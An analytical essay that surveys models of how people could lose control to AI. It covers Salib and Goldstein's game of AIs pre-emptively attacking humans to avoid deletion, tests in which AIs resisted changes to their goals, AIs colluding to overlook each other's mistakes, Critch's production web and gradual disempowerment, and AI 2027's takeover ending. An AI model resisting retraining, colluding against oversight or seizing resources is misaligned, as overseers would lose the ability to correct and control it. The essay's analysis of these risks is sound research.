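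Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company has a strong reason to replace the first with the second. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company. Each side therefore does best to permanently disable the other before the other strikes. Salib and Goldstein model the situation with these payoffs, in which only the order matters.

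| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, an AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game Axelrod used in his tournaments. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects deletion.

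Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted. People could still put the AI to work for them, but would have to treat it better. If it obeyed, it might get a payoff of 1,500 and people 3,500. It would then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and people would prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone. But a small change in the numbers ruins the result. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people must give up more than 1,000 to satisfy the AI, but would prefer the arrangement only if they gave up less than 999. People's promise to respect the right is also hard to believe, since whatever the AI gains from it, people lose.

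### Why contracts might change the game

Trade differs because both sides gain. Salib and Goldstein start with a sale between strangers. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If either side cheats, by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Because both fear being cheated, they don't trade, and each gets 1. If a court can make a cheater pay compensation, cheating yields only 2, less than the 3 from an honest sale, so the sale goes ahead.

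People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would remain to enforce it after a breach. They could, however, make small, enforceable deals. A company might give an AI some computing time to use as it liked, in return for a new vaccine. Each side would gain 3 units, and they could make another deal the next day, whereas an attack could happen only once. After 1,667 deals, each side would have gained 5,001 units, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

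The other rights support the right to make contracts. An AI needs property rights because it gains nothing from a deal if its owner can confiscate the payment. It also needs to be able to sue anyone who harms it, because an offer from someone free to destroy it is closer to a threat.

The figure of 1,667 depends on both sides valuing a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, so no number of deals can match an attack worth 5,000. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal, which is about 20% a year if the parties deal once a day. A risk that the arrangement will collapse lowers the value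 of future deals in the same way.

A more basic problem with comparing an income with a single prize is that an AI that seized people's land and power stations could keep using them. In the example of the loaf, the AI can gain 9 chips an hour from trade or 20 from the person's resources, which comes to 9,000 or 20,000 chips after a thousand hours. Repetition favours trade only if each round of trade is worth more than a round's use of the resources the AI could take, or if the fight would destroy most of them.

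Even when the deals are worth more, mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. If trade will be worth 6,000 in all, an AI should trade as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. If trade will be worth only 5,001, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to make attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights while AIs are still weak, because the sacrifice would be a believable sign that people mean to cooperate.

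They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with one another have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about groups with similar abilities, neither of which could easily do without the other's work, but weak evidence about how a much more capable party would behave.

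Salib and Goldstein draw partly on free-market economics. They cite Hayek for the idea that people would learn from prices which of their skills AIs wanted, and Coase on the costs of bargaining. But they would also restrict AIs in ways that few libertarians would restrict people, by forbidding them to improve themselves without human oversight, making them disclose how they use computing power, and denying them any general right to privacy.

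### Who would enforce the contracts?

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 podcast interview, Filan asked why reputation would not be enough. He said that going to court costs more than most purchases are worth, and that people trust an airline partly because they could complain about it in public. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but thought it depended on law. If an AI had no legal rights, Salib said, its owner could lawfully empty its wallet at any time. Communities that manage without courts tend to be small, with members who deal with one another repeatedly.

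Courts would find it harder to restrain an AI than a person, because they rely on force to back their orders. A court could fine an AI for failing to deliver a vaccine, but if the AI could defeat the police and the army, only the prospect of losing future trade would stop it from ignoring the court. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing AIs resisted people's attempts to change their goals.

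The AIs would also have to trust human courts. Voters might later tax AIs so heavily that their property became worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies cannot vote either, yet few governments tax them into ruin, because the companies would stop doing business there. This reply is reasonable as long as people need what the AIs sell.

### What if the gap keeps widening?

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail with an AI so powerful that it could attack with almost no losses and had no use for trade. They think an AI could become very powerful before reaching that point, because it would have to be able to win quickly and with few losses, before people could destroy the things it wanted.

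They illustrate the cost of war with two sides that each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. But if an AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it can expect about 98% from fighting. A peaceful bargain still exists, but people would keep at most 2% of everything, however much they owned before. In a very large economy, 2% might still pay for the comfortable retirement that Hanson imagined, but this would not amount to respect for existing property rights.

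Trade may also stop being worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein think this depends on what the AI is short of. If it lacks processors, the food and electricity that people use are of little use to it, and it may hire people to maintain its servers. If it lacks energy, its best course is to seize the world's power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a powerful AI might invent fusion reactors and so end its energy shortage. It might equally build more processors until energy became scarce again, since chip factories and data centres both use power.

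If humans and AIs expect the gap in their capabilities to widen, cooperation could break down even while trade still benefits both. In the model, cooperation requires that neither side knows when trade will end. If both can foresee the year when the AI will no longer need people, people have a reason to attack before then, and the AI has a reason to attack before they do.

Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would at worst delay the war, because in their model war is almost certain without those rights. They acknowledge that delay could be dangerous if the AI used its earnings to grow stronger, so they want rules against self-improvement and buying weapons. They also suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if people were losing. The AI would then gain much less from winning, while people could still use ordinary computers.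 The deterrent works only if the AI cannot disable it first or stockpile enough chips to do without new ones.

### What if the AIs can be copied?

In textbook examples of comparative advantage, a lawyer hires someone to prepare her tax return because her time is limited. An AI, however, can copy itself until it runs short of the hardware and energy needed to run the copies, so resources that keep a person alive might instead run part of another copy. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce, since AIs could soon outnumber humans many times over. Enforcing that restriction would be at least as hard as enforcing Hughes's limit on uploads.

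Copying also affects the price of human work. If many AIs with different goals wanted a person's loaf, they would bid its price towards ten chips. If the AIs were all copies acting together, people would have only one customer, which could keep the price near one chip. Salib and Goldstein treat "AIs" as a single player in their game. They think this may be realistic, because copies with identical goals could coordinate and the first such AI might discourage investment in others.

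Hanson expected robots to keep the law because they would need it to live with one another. If the robots are a million copies that want the same things, they will have few disputes to settle, and his case for shared law loses its main support. Human owners would be safer among AIs that distrusted one another, as long as those AIs could not agree to divide up what people owned.

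## Which market assumptions remain in models of competing AIs?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes AIs that reach such an agreement. Three networks of self-building factories divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting one another, and people die out in every sector.

A post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch is the starting point for current models of how people could lose control to many competing AIs without any single AI seizing power.

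### The production web

Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run a company. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies without it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Together with robot factories, they can eventually make everything they need without outside suppliers. Critch calls this network the "production web". One company in the network develops software that can do engineering and improve the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced most of the companies' workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

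At first people are much better off, because the companies sell them many cheap goods. But the companies pay one another in digital currencies that regulators cannot trace, and even their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

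Critch tells the story four times with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract them. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either loosen theirs too or lose importance. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one member wanders off and another takes the lead. In the production web, competitive pressure leads to the same result by eliminating slower ways of making things.

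The retellings show which details can change without changing the ending. Because Critch put the same competitive pressure into every version, they are not independent evidence that the ending would happen.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. It starts from the premise that these institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions depend on people to do their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. Once AI does the work, the dependence ends, and deliberate control weakens too.

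A government needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. It therefore has reason to educate them and keep them fairly content, and they can refuse its orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police would also need its citizens less, and might be able to stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AIs to draft and explain the laws.

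Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear with it. That limit would no longer apply if AIs wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney shows that machines can easily reproduce a cultural pattern, but it is weak evidence that culture could escape human selection. People spread Sydney because it interested them, and companies now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour.

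Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Attempts to fix this can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money, people come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. All of this can happen without any AI scheming, even if each one does exactly what its owner asked.

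In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say over what happens, while in the worse one they cannot obtain food or energy. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which Critch put an additional 50% chance on people gradually ceding control to AI in a way that kills them all, mostly between 2030 and 2040. That figure is his personal judgement, as neither model produces a number.

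The documented links between *Gradual Disempowerment* and free-market economists are indirect, through the transhumanists. The paper's bibliography includes Bostrom, Alexander and three works by Hanson, but nothing by Hayek, Coase or either Friedman. Kulveit and colleagues cite *The Age of Em* for the point that AI workers are easy to copy.

### Failures of coordination, and too much of it

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a range of dangers rather than a single path to disaster. It divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven risk factors, including selection pressures and problems of commitment and trust.

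People could lose control in a different way under each heading. Two AIs that run neighbouring power grids might cause a blackout because each expected the other to cut demand. Two AIs that advise rival states might start a war because neither could trust the other's promises. Two AIs that are supposed to check each other's work might agree to overlook each other's mistakes. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. If engineers found a way for AIs to make promises they could not break, wars between them would be less likely, but AIs would also be less likely to supervise each other honestly.

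### Four assumptions about competition

The arguments of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues can be tested against four assumptions that often appear in stories about competing AIs.

| Assumption | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues | Does the conclusion need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot bind themselves | Assumes it of people, but lets AIs make a pact | Argue that it is very hard, not impossible | Yes, where the rivals are people |
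| Selection favours whatever expands fastest | States it and relies on its plausibility | Argue for it from several incentives | Only a weaker version |
| A firm or AI acts as one maximiser | Uses it as a loose description | Do without it for AIs | Not for loss of influence, but partly for extinction |
| Governments react but do not steer | Assumes it, with variations | Reject it, since states have their own reasons to adopt AI | Only that governments stop steering for their citizens |

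### Does the fastest competitor always win?

Kulveit and colleagues write that people who resist the pressure to automate "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". How soon that happens depends on how strong the competition is. Suppose a company takes in $100 million a year and spends $80 million, and keeping people in charge of its decisions costs another $5 million. It still makes a profit of $15 million and can carry on for years. Under perfect competition, prices fall until the most efficient firms only cover their costs, and the same $5 million would put the company out of business. In the pricing experiments described earlier, AI sellers often kept prices well above the competitive level. Slower, human-run firms could also survive in markets like those.

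Displacement through growth alone can also take a long time. If automated companies start with 1% of a market and their sales grow 5% a year relative to everyone else's, they need about 190 years to reach 99%. If the advantage is 50% a year, they need about 23. The production web forms much faster because most companies buy the new software instead of waiting for a rival to put them out of business. Its early stages depend more on imitation than on selection, and require only that managers notice a cheaper way to work.

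In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. For historical evidence, he looks to farming, which he suggests began such a change. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming.

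He also gives evidence on the other side. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would probably make their economies more competitive. Rivals have not conquered or bankrupted these countries as a result. Constitutions and religious customs have also lasted for centuries without being obviously efficient.

Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can afford inefficient choices. Technology also changes so quickly that the best practice has no time to spread everywhere before it is replaced. If growth and invention eventually stop, both protections will disappear. This is a good reason to worry about the distant future, but it gives less support to scenarios about the next few decades. AI is likely to make technology change even faster in that period, which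 would leave best practices too little time to spread unless competition speeds up just as much.

### Does each firm have to be a maximiser?

Critch writes that each company in the web could loosely be said to maximise production, but that its real objectives are opaque networks of parameters trained to produce good business results. He also avoids treating the competitive process itself as an agent, because he thinks this would cause confusion.

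A company's objective matters most at the end of the story. A company in the web that faithfully served its shareholders could automate as fully as its rivals, trade in the same network and produce as cheaply. But it would stop short of destroying the air its shareholders breathe, and if every company were like it, all would have reason to support a rule against doing so. Competition can explain why machines replace managers, but explaining extinction also requires companies that no longer serve their owners' interests, or owners who cannot agree on such a rule.

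Kulveit and colleagues assume less, arguing that institutions can drift away from people's interests even when every AI follows its instructions, because the instructions come from firms and governments with narrow aims. They come closer to assuming a maximiser when they describe the worst case for the state, a government that "optimizes" for its own survival and power. But they also explain how this could happen, since a government with automated police would no longer have human officers who might refuse an order.

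*Multi-Agent Risks* lists "emergent agency" as a risk factor. A group of simple programs might together pursue something that none of them pursues alone. An analyst who treats each program as a maximiser would then look for goals in the individual programs rather than in the group.

### Three ways out of the race

Assadi asks what would have to be true for competition to decide the future, rather than assuming that rivals cannot bind themselves. He finds three conditions, any one of which could prevent competition from deciding it.

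A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate states could do the same through strong coordination, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. If defence were much easier than attack, a community could also ignore the competition, because a richer neighbour could not conquer it. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. However, a government that is safe from its rivals may treat its own people badly, as North Korea's does.

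Assadi expects technology to remove some of the obstacles to agreement. States may fight because each overestimates its own strength and cannot prove its real strength without giving away secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else, might allow a state to show that it could retaliate without revealing where its missiles are. Making states keep their promises is harder. Courts can enforce contracts between firms, but nobody can compel a sovereign state to keep a treaty.

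If competition is certain to decide the future when there is no world government, coordination fails and defence is too weak, then the chance that it decides the future is at least the chance that all three happen. Suppose someone puts a 60% chance on there being no world government, a 50% chance on coordination failing in that case, and a 50% chance on defence being too weak if coordination also fails. The chance that competition decides the future is then at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%.

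Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss the danger. By the same arithmetic, the danger falls below 1% if each way out has a 79% chance of working even after the others have failed. But 79% is high for the later ones, because whatever prevented a world government, such as distrust between great powers, would probably make treaties harder too.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar view from the opposite starting point. They discuss requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AIs may own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them, because the more a rule reduces profit, the greater the reward for evading it. Countries that refused to give up the profit might also end up with the strongest economies. They add that intervention is still possible, so their conclusion depends on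 coordination failing.

### Companies that held back in 2026

If competition made restraint impossible, no leading AI company would ever slow down alone. Two did so in the autumn of 2026.

In September OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during testing, and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it. This is only moderate evidence of a commercial sacrifice, because a model that fails safety tests may also be a worse product and a legal risk. The interruption was also short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

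Anthropic's decision is a clearer case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

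The harm to Anthropic is easy to exaggerate. According to Mozilla's figures, given earlier, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If a six-week delay in training delayed the finished model equally, a rival that kept going would gain a 2^(1.4/5.5)-fold advantage in task length, or about 1.2-fold. That would be a disadvantage for a company selling to the same customers, but few would expect it to be fatal.

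The delay probably does little to slow AI as a whole, because other companies carry on, and so does Anthropic's smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One company can therefore show some restraint, but its restraint alone is unlikely to change the outcome much. This fits the arguments of Assadi and of Kulveit and colleagues better than it fits the crude claim that nobody can ever hold back.

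A rule for all companies would do more. Amodei proposed that each company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in its own AI research, and said that Anthropic would begin with 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. In the takeoff model, researchers lose little by waiting because they keep using the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the takeoff model, but the reasoning about the older AI would apply in many other takeoff models.

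Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making AI safe will probably take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement will likely be necessary. He would have America pause now to show China that its offer of an agreement is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. One company's six weeks of restraint does not test their disagreement, which is about what states can promise one another.

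In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. Like Assadi, they treat the inability to bind rivals as a problem that people might solve.

### Do governments only react?

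In Critch's stories, governments lose track of the companies' payments, compete to attract the companies, or find that they could shut them down only through a civil war. In the version with the factory networks, the AIs give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

One obstacle in the main story does come from free-market economics. People cannot make a legal case against the companies because courts judge monopolies by the "consumer welfare standard", which is based on whether customers are worse off, for example through higher prices. Chicago economists and lawyers did much to establish this standard in American law. Companies that flood the market with cheap goods easily meet it. A court that could also act against concentrated power would have grounds to intervene much earlier. But changing the standard would not save people in the story, because the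 companies also act faster than regulators and make themselves hard to do without.

Kulveit and colleagues describe governments as active participants that adopt AI eagerly because they fear other states, want cheaper administration and prefer officials who cannot disobey. Governments may steer events energetically, but in a direction that leaves their citizens with less influence. This argument is based more on the history of taxation and war than on any belief that markets work best when left alone.

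*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A government that could interrupt the advance would therefore stop these scenarios from unfolding.

In June, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to one newsletter (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). If that is right, a state can still halt the sale of a leading company's main product. The event is weak evidence about the later stages of Critch's story, in which people depend on the companies for their basic needs, because in 2026 the companies still depended on human staff and on ordinary banks and courts.

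The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed in September, is a gentler form of steering. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". In early December the companies and the government agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists January dates for control standards and board reviews. These steps could give outsiders better information about the companies' work, but they do not limit what a company may build.

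The government's aims are also mixed. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the task force in charge has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI, but its headline gives another purpose, preventing overregulation. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that one of the task force's two heads is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. That could matter a great deal, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products might be illegal. The state therefore partly decides whether AI companies can bind themselves to such an agreement.

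Keeping the accord has not yet conflicted with anyone's profits. The first deadline, for hiring auditors, is also one of the cheapest to meet. If a company delayed a valuable model because an auditor objected, while a rival released its own, that would be much better evidence about whether such promises hold.

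## Which market assumptions remain in models of AI taking over the economy?

People could also lose control of the economy to AIs through ownership, competition and dependence, without anyone breaking a promise or a law or seizing power by force. Forecasts of an economy run by AIs tend to assume that property titles survive the transition, that owning shares brings control, and that competitive markets set wages and growth. Hanson's advice to live on investments works only if property titles are secure and companies keep paying their shareholders.

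Even then, people could end up with a very small part of the economy. Suppose it grows at 45% a year, the rate in Hanson's growth model, while the capital that people own grows at 40%. With continuous growth, the human share after t years is its starting value multiplied by

e^(0.40t) / e^(0.45t) = e^(−0.05t)

After ten years the share is 61% of its starting value, and after fifty years it is 8%. Human wealth grows 55-fold in the first ten years, so people might not notice anything wrong.

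Humans' share of capital could shrink simply because people spend some of their returns while other owners reinvest everything. AIs cannot own property today, but a charitable foundation can, and it has no human owner. If AIs came to manage such foundations, humans could lose control of capital without anyone violating property rights.

### Who would inherit an automated economy?

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about what happens if AIs remain property. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

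Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulate capital, each new unit earns less and wages rise, because a worker can use only so much equipment. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. Robots would remove this correction because they could use the extra hammers. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20% and 40%, and with full automation it would approach 100%.

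Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest recorded national figure for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

This makes Hanson's advice to hold property and mutual funds look too simple. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house near Kansas City doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Stocks should do better, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. Many of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

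People's shares of wealth can shrink in the same way. If one family's capital grows at 45% a year and another's at 40%, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's grows twelvefold over fifty years. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with those who start richest, save most and invest for the very long run.

Their remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, which they think would need international agreement. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she sends all her new investment to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At 100%, this would take less than a year.

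The tax also depends on voters keeping some power after they stop being useful as workers. Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power by being "sufficient for destruction" as well as by being necessary for production, since AI may let more and more people do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. This is a fragile basis for democracy, because a government that feared such attacks would have a strong reason to watch everyone closely. Trammell and Patel also mention that a robotic army could suppress a revolt.

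So they claim only that owning capital determines who gets the income, not that it protects most people. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* goes further and argues that it would not protect the owners either. Millidge criticizes the idea that humanity could become a class of rentiers who contribute almost nothing and live well off an economy that AIs run, though he grants that this is possible and may be close to the best outcome for people.

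The disagreement is about how much legal ownership is worth once the owner no longer understands the business. British landowners kept most of their estates through the Industrial Revolution, but over the following century they lost much of their political power to people whose wealth came from other sources. Many stayed rich for generations, so the parallel is better evidence that human owners would lose influence than that they would become destitute. It is also limited because the landowners' tenants and bankers were no cleverer than they were, whereas a superintelligent AI would be cleverer than its owners.

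Other critics of the essay split in a similar way. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) lists the factors he kept losing track of, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. He does not list whether property titles hold. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the key assumptions in these debates are often unstated and sometimes absurd.

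### Shares without votes

Ownership and control of companies have already separated, and Anthropic is a clear example. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it set out five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes what each class does, and four of them separate ownership from control.

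| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | Yes | At most 49.9% in total |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | None | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |

The filing warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If the founders cannot agree how to vote their single Class F share, it is voted in the same proportions as the public's votes.

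The founders' control hardly depends on their wealth. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million Class N shares make up about 5% of the company. The seven founders therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. If they keep their pledges to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

Investors bought the shares anyway. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale and a concurrent private sale, and the shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the offer price of $83. The arrangement is not unusual. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

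Competition for investors' money has evidently not forced companies to give shareholders control. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with several classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. That may be because founders of the most promising companies can insist on this structure, so the result is weak evidence that the structure itself helps.

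A similar rule could give human owners a permanent majority of votes in every company that AIs ran, which might keep them in control even after their share of wealth had shrunk to 8%. But Anthropic's Class F share matters because directors and courts will act on the vote count. Human owners' votes would matter much less if the managers were AIs whose decisions the owners could not understand.

### When employers and states stop needing people

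Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are more concerned with people who own little. They expect "pyramid replacement", in which companies stop hiring at entry level and then lay off staff at higher and higher ranks. Once AI does the work, they argue, companies and governments will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, they compare this situation to that of states that depend on oil revenue.

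An example with invented figures shows how AI could change a government's incentive to fund schools. A government that taxes pay at 30% spends $1 billion on schools, which raises its citizens' future pay by $5 billion. It gets back $1.5 billion in tax, more than it spent. If AI cuts the gain in pay to $1 billion, the government gets back only $300 million.

A government that answers to voters might build the schools anyway. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can counteract the incentive. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* thought that comparing Norway with the Congo proved little because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

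Drago and Laine warn in their summaries of *The Intelligence Curse* that today's power structures may become permanent, with no way left for anyone to rise. The same reader objected that this seems to rest on an unstated assumption that AI progress will stop just when AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous, leaving a handful of people in charge of systems at about the same level. If the systems kept improving, those people might lose control of them too.

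Readers can easily mistake the argument of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, for one about money. A note added at the top explains that "capital" includes factories and data centres, and that the main worry is humanity's collective position rather than inequality between people. On that reading, giving everyone shares would solve only part of the problem, because a shareholder who contributes nothing still depends on others' willingness to pay dividends.

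### The robot economy of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, depends much less on markets. The United States and China set up special economic zones where superhuman AIs can build robot factories without the usual permits. Kokotajlo and colleagues base their growth estimate on how fast factories could reproduce. A modern car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so they reason that factories that built robots and more factories might double about as fast. Hanson reasoned similarly in *The Age of Em*. Prices and competition play little part in the scenario, and the factories could grow just as quickly under state orders.

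Rivalry does matter, but it is rivalry between two governments. Each lets its AIs expand because it fears the other will do so first.

Property titles survive in only one of the scenario's two endings. In that ending, the leading American company slows down and makes its AI safe. People with the right investments become extremely rich, but even the richest rank below the small group who control the AIs. In the other ending, the robot economy fills the zones and much of the ocean until only the land that people occupy is left. Titles remain valid until the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons, which makes the titles worthless.

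Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore treat secure property as a result of who controls the AIs in both endings, not as a premise. Their biggest assumption is about how quickly superhuman AIs could overcome shortages of materials, power and working factories.

### Wages when machines can do the work

Economists have concentrated on the narrower question of what happens to pay. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, sets out the discipline's predictions in his recent lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which he wrote with Donghyun Suh, presents one of the best-known models. It ranks human tasks by how much computation each requires, and machines take over harder and harder tasks as computing improves.

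As in Hanson's version with gradual automation, more machines raise the pay for the tasks that people still do, but automation also lowers that pay by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Wages may rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be. Otherwise, wages collapse once machines reach the limit, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

A stripped-down version with invented figures shows the effect. Let L be the number of workers, K the number of machines and s the share of tasks that machines can do. Each machine equals one worker at those tasks, and one task is a poor substitute for another. Output is then

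Y = 1 / (s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

and the wage is ((1 − s)Y/L)². These formulas hold as long as workers do only what machines cannot. When machines can do everything, output is simply K + L. The table sets L at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 36 | 31 | 9.5 | 31% |
| 100% | 36 | 37 | 1 | 3% |

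Automating more tasks without adding machines cuts the wage by more than two thirds. Quadrupling the number of machines then raises it to almost three times its original level. When the last tasks are automated, output reaches its highest point and the wage falls to what a single machine earns.

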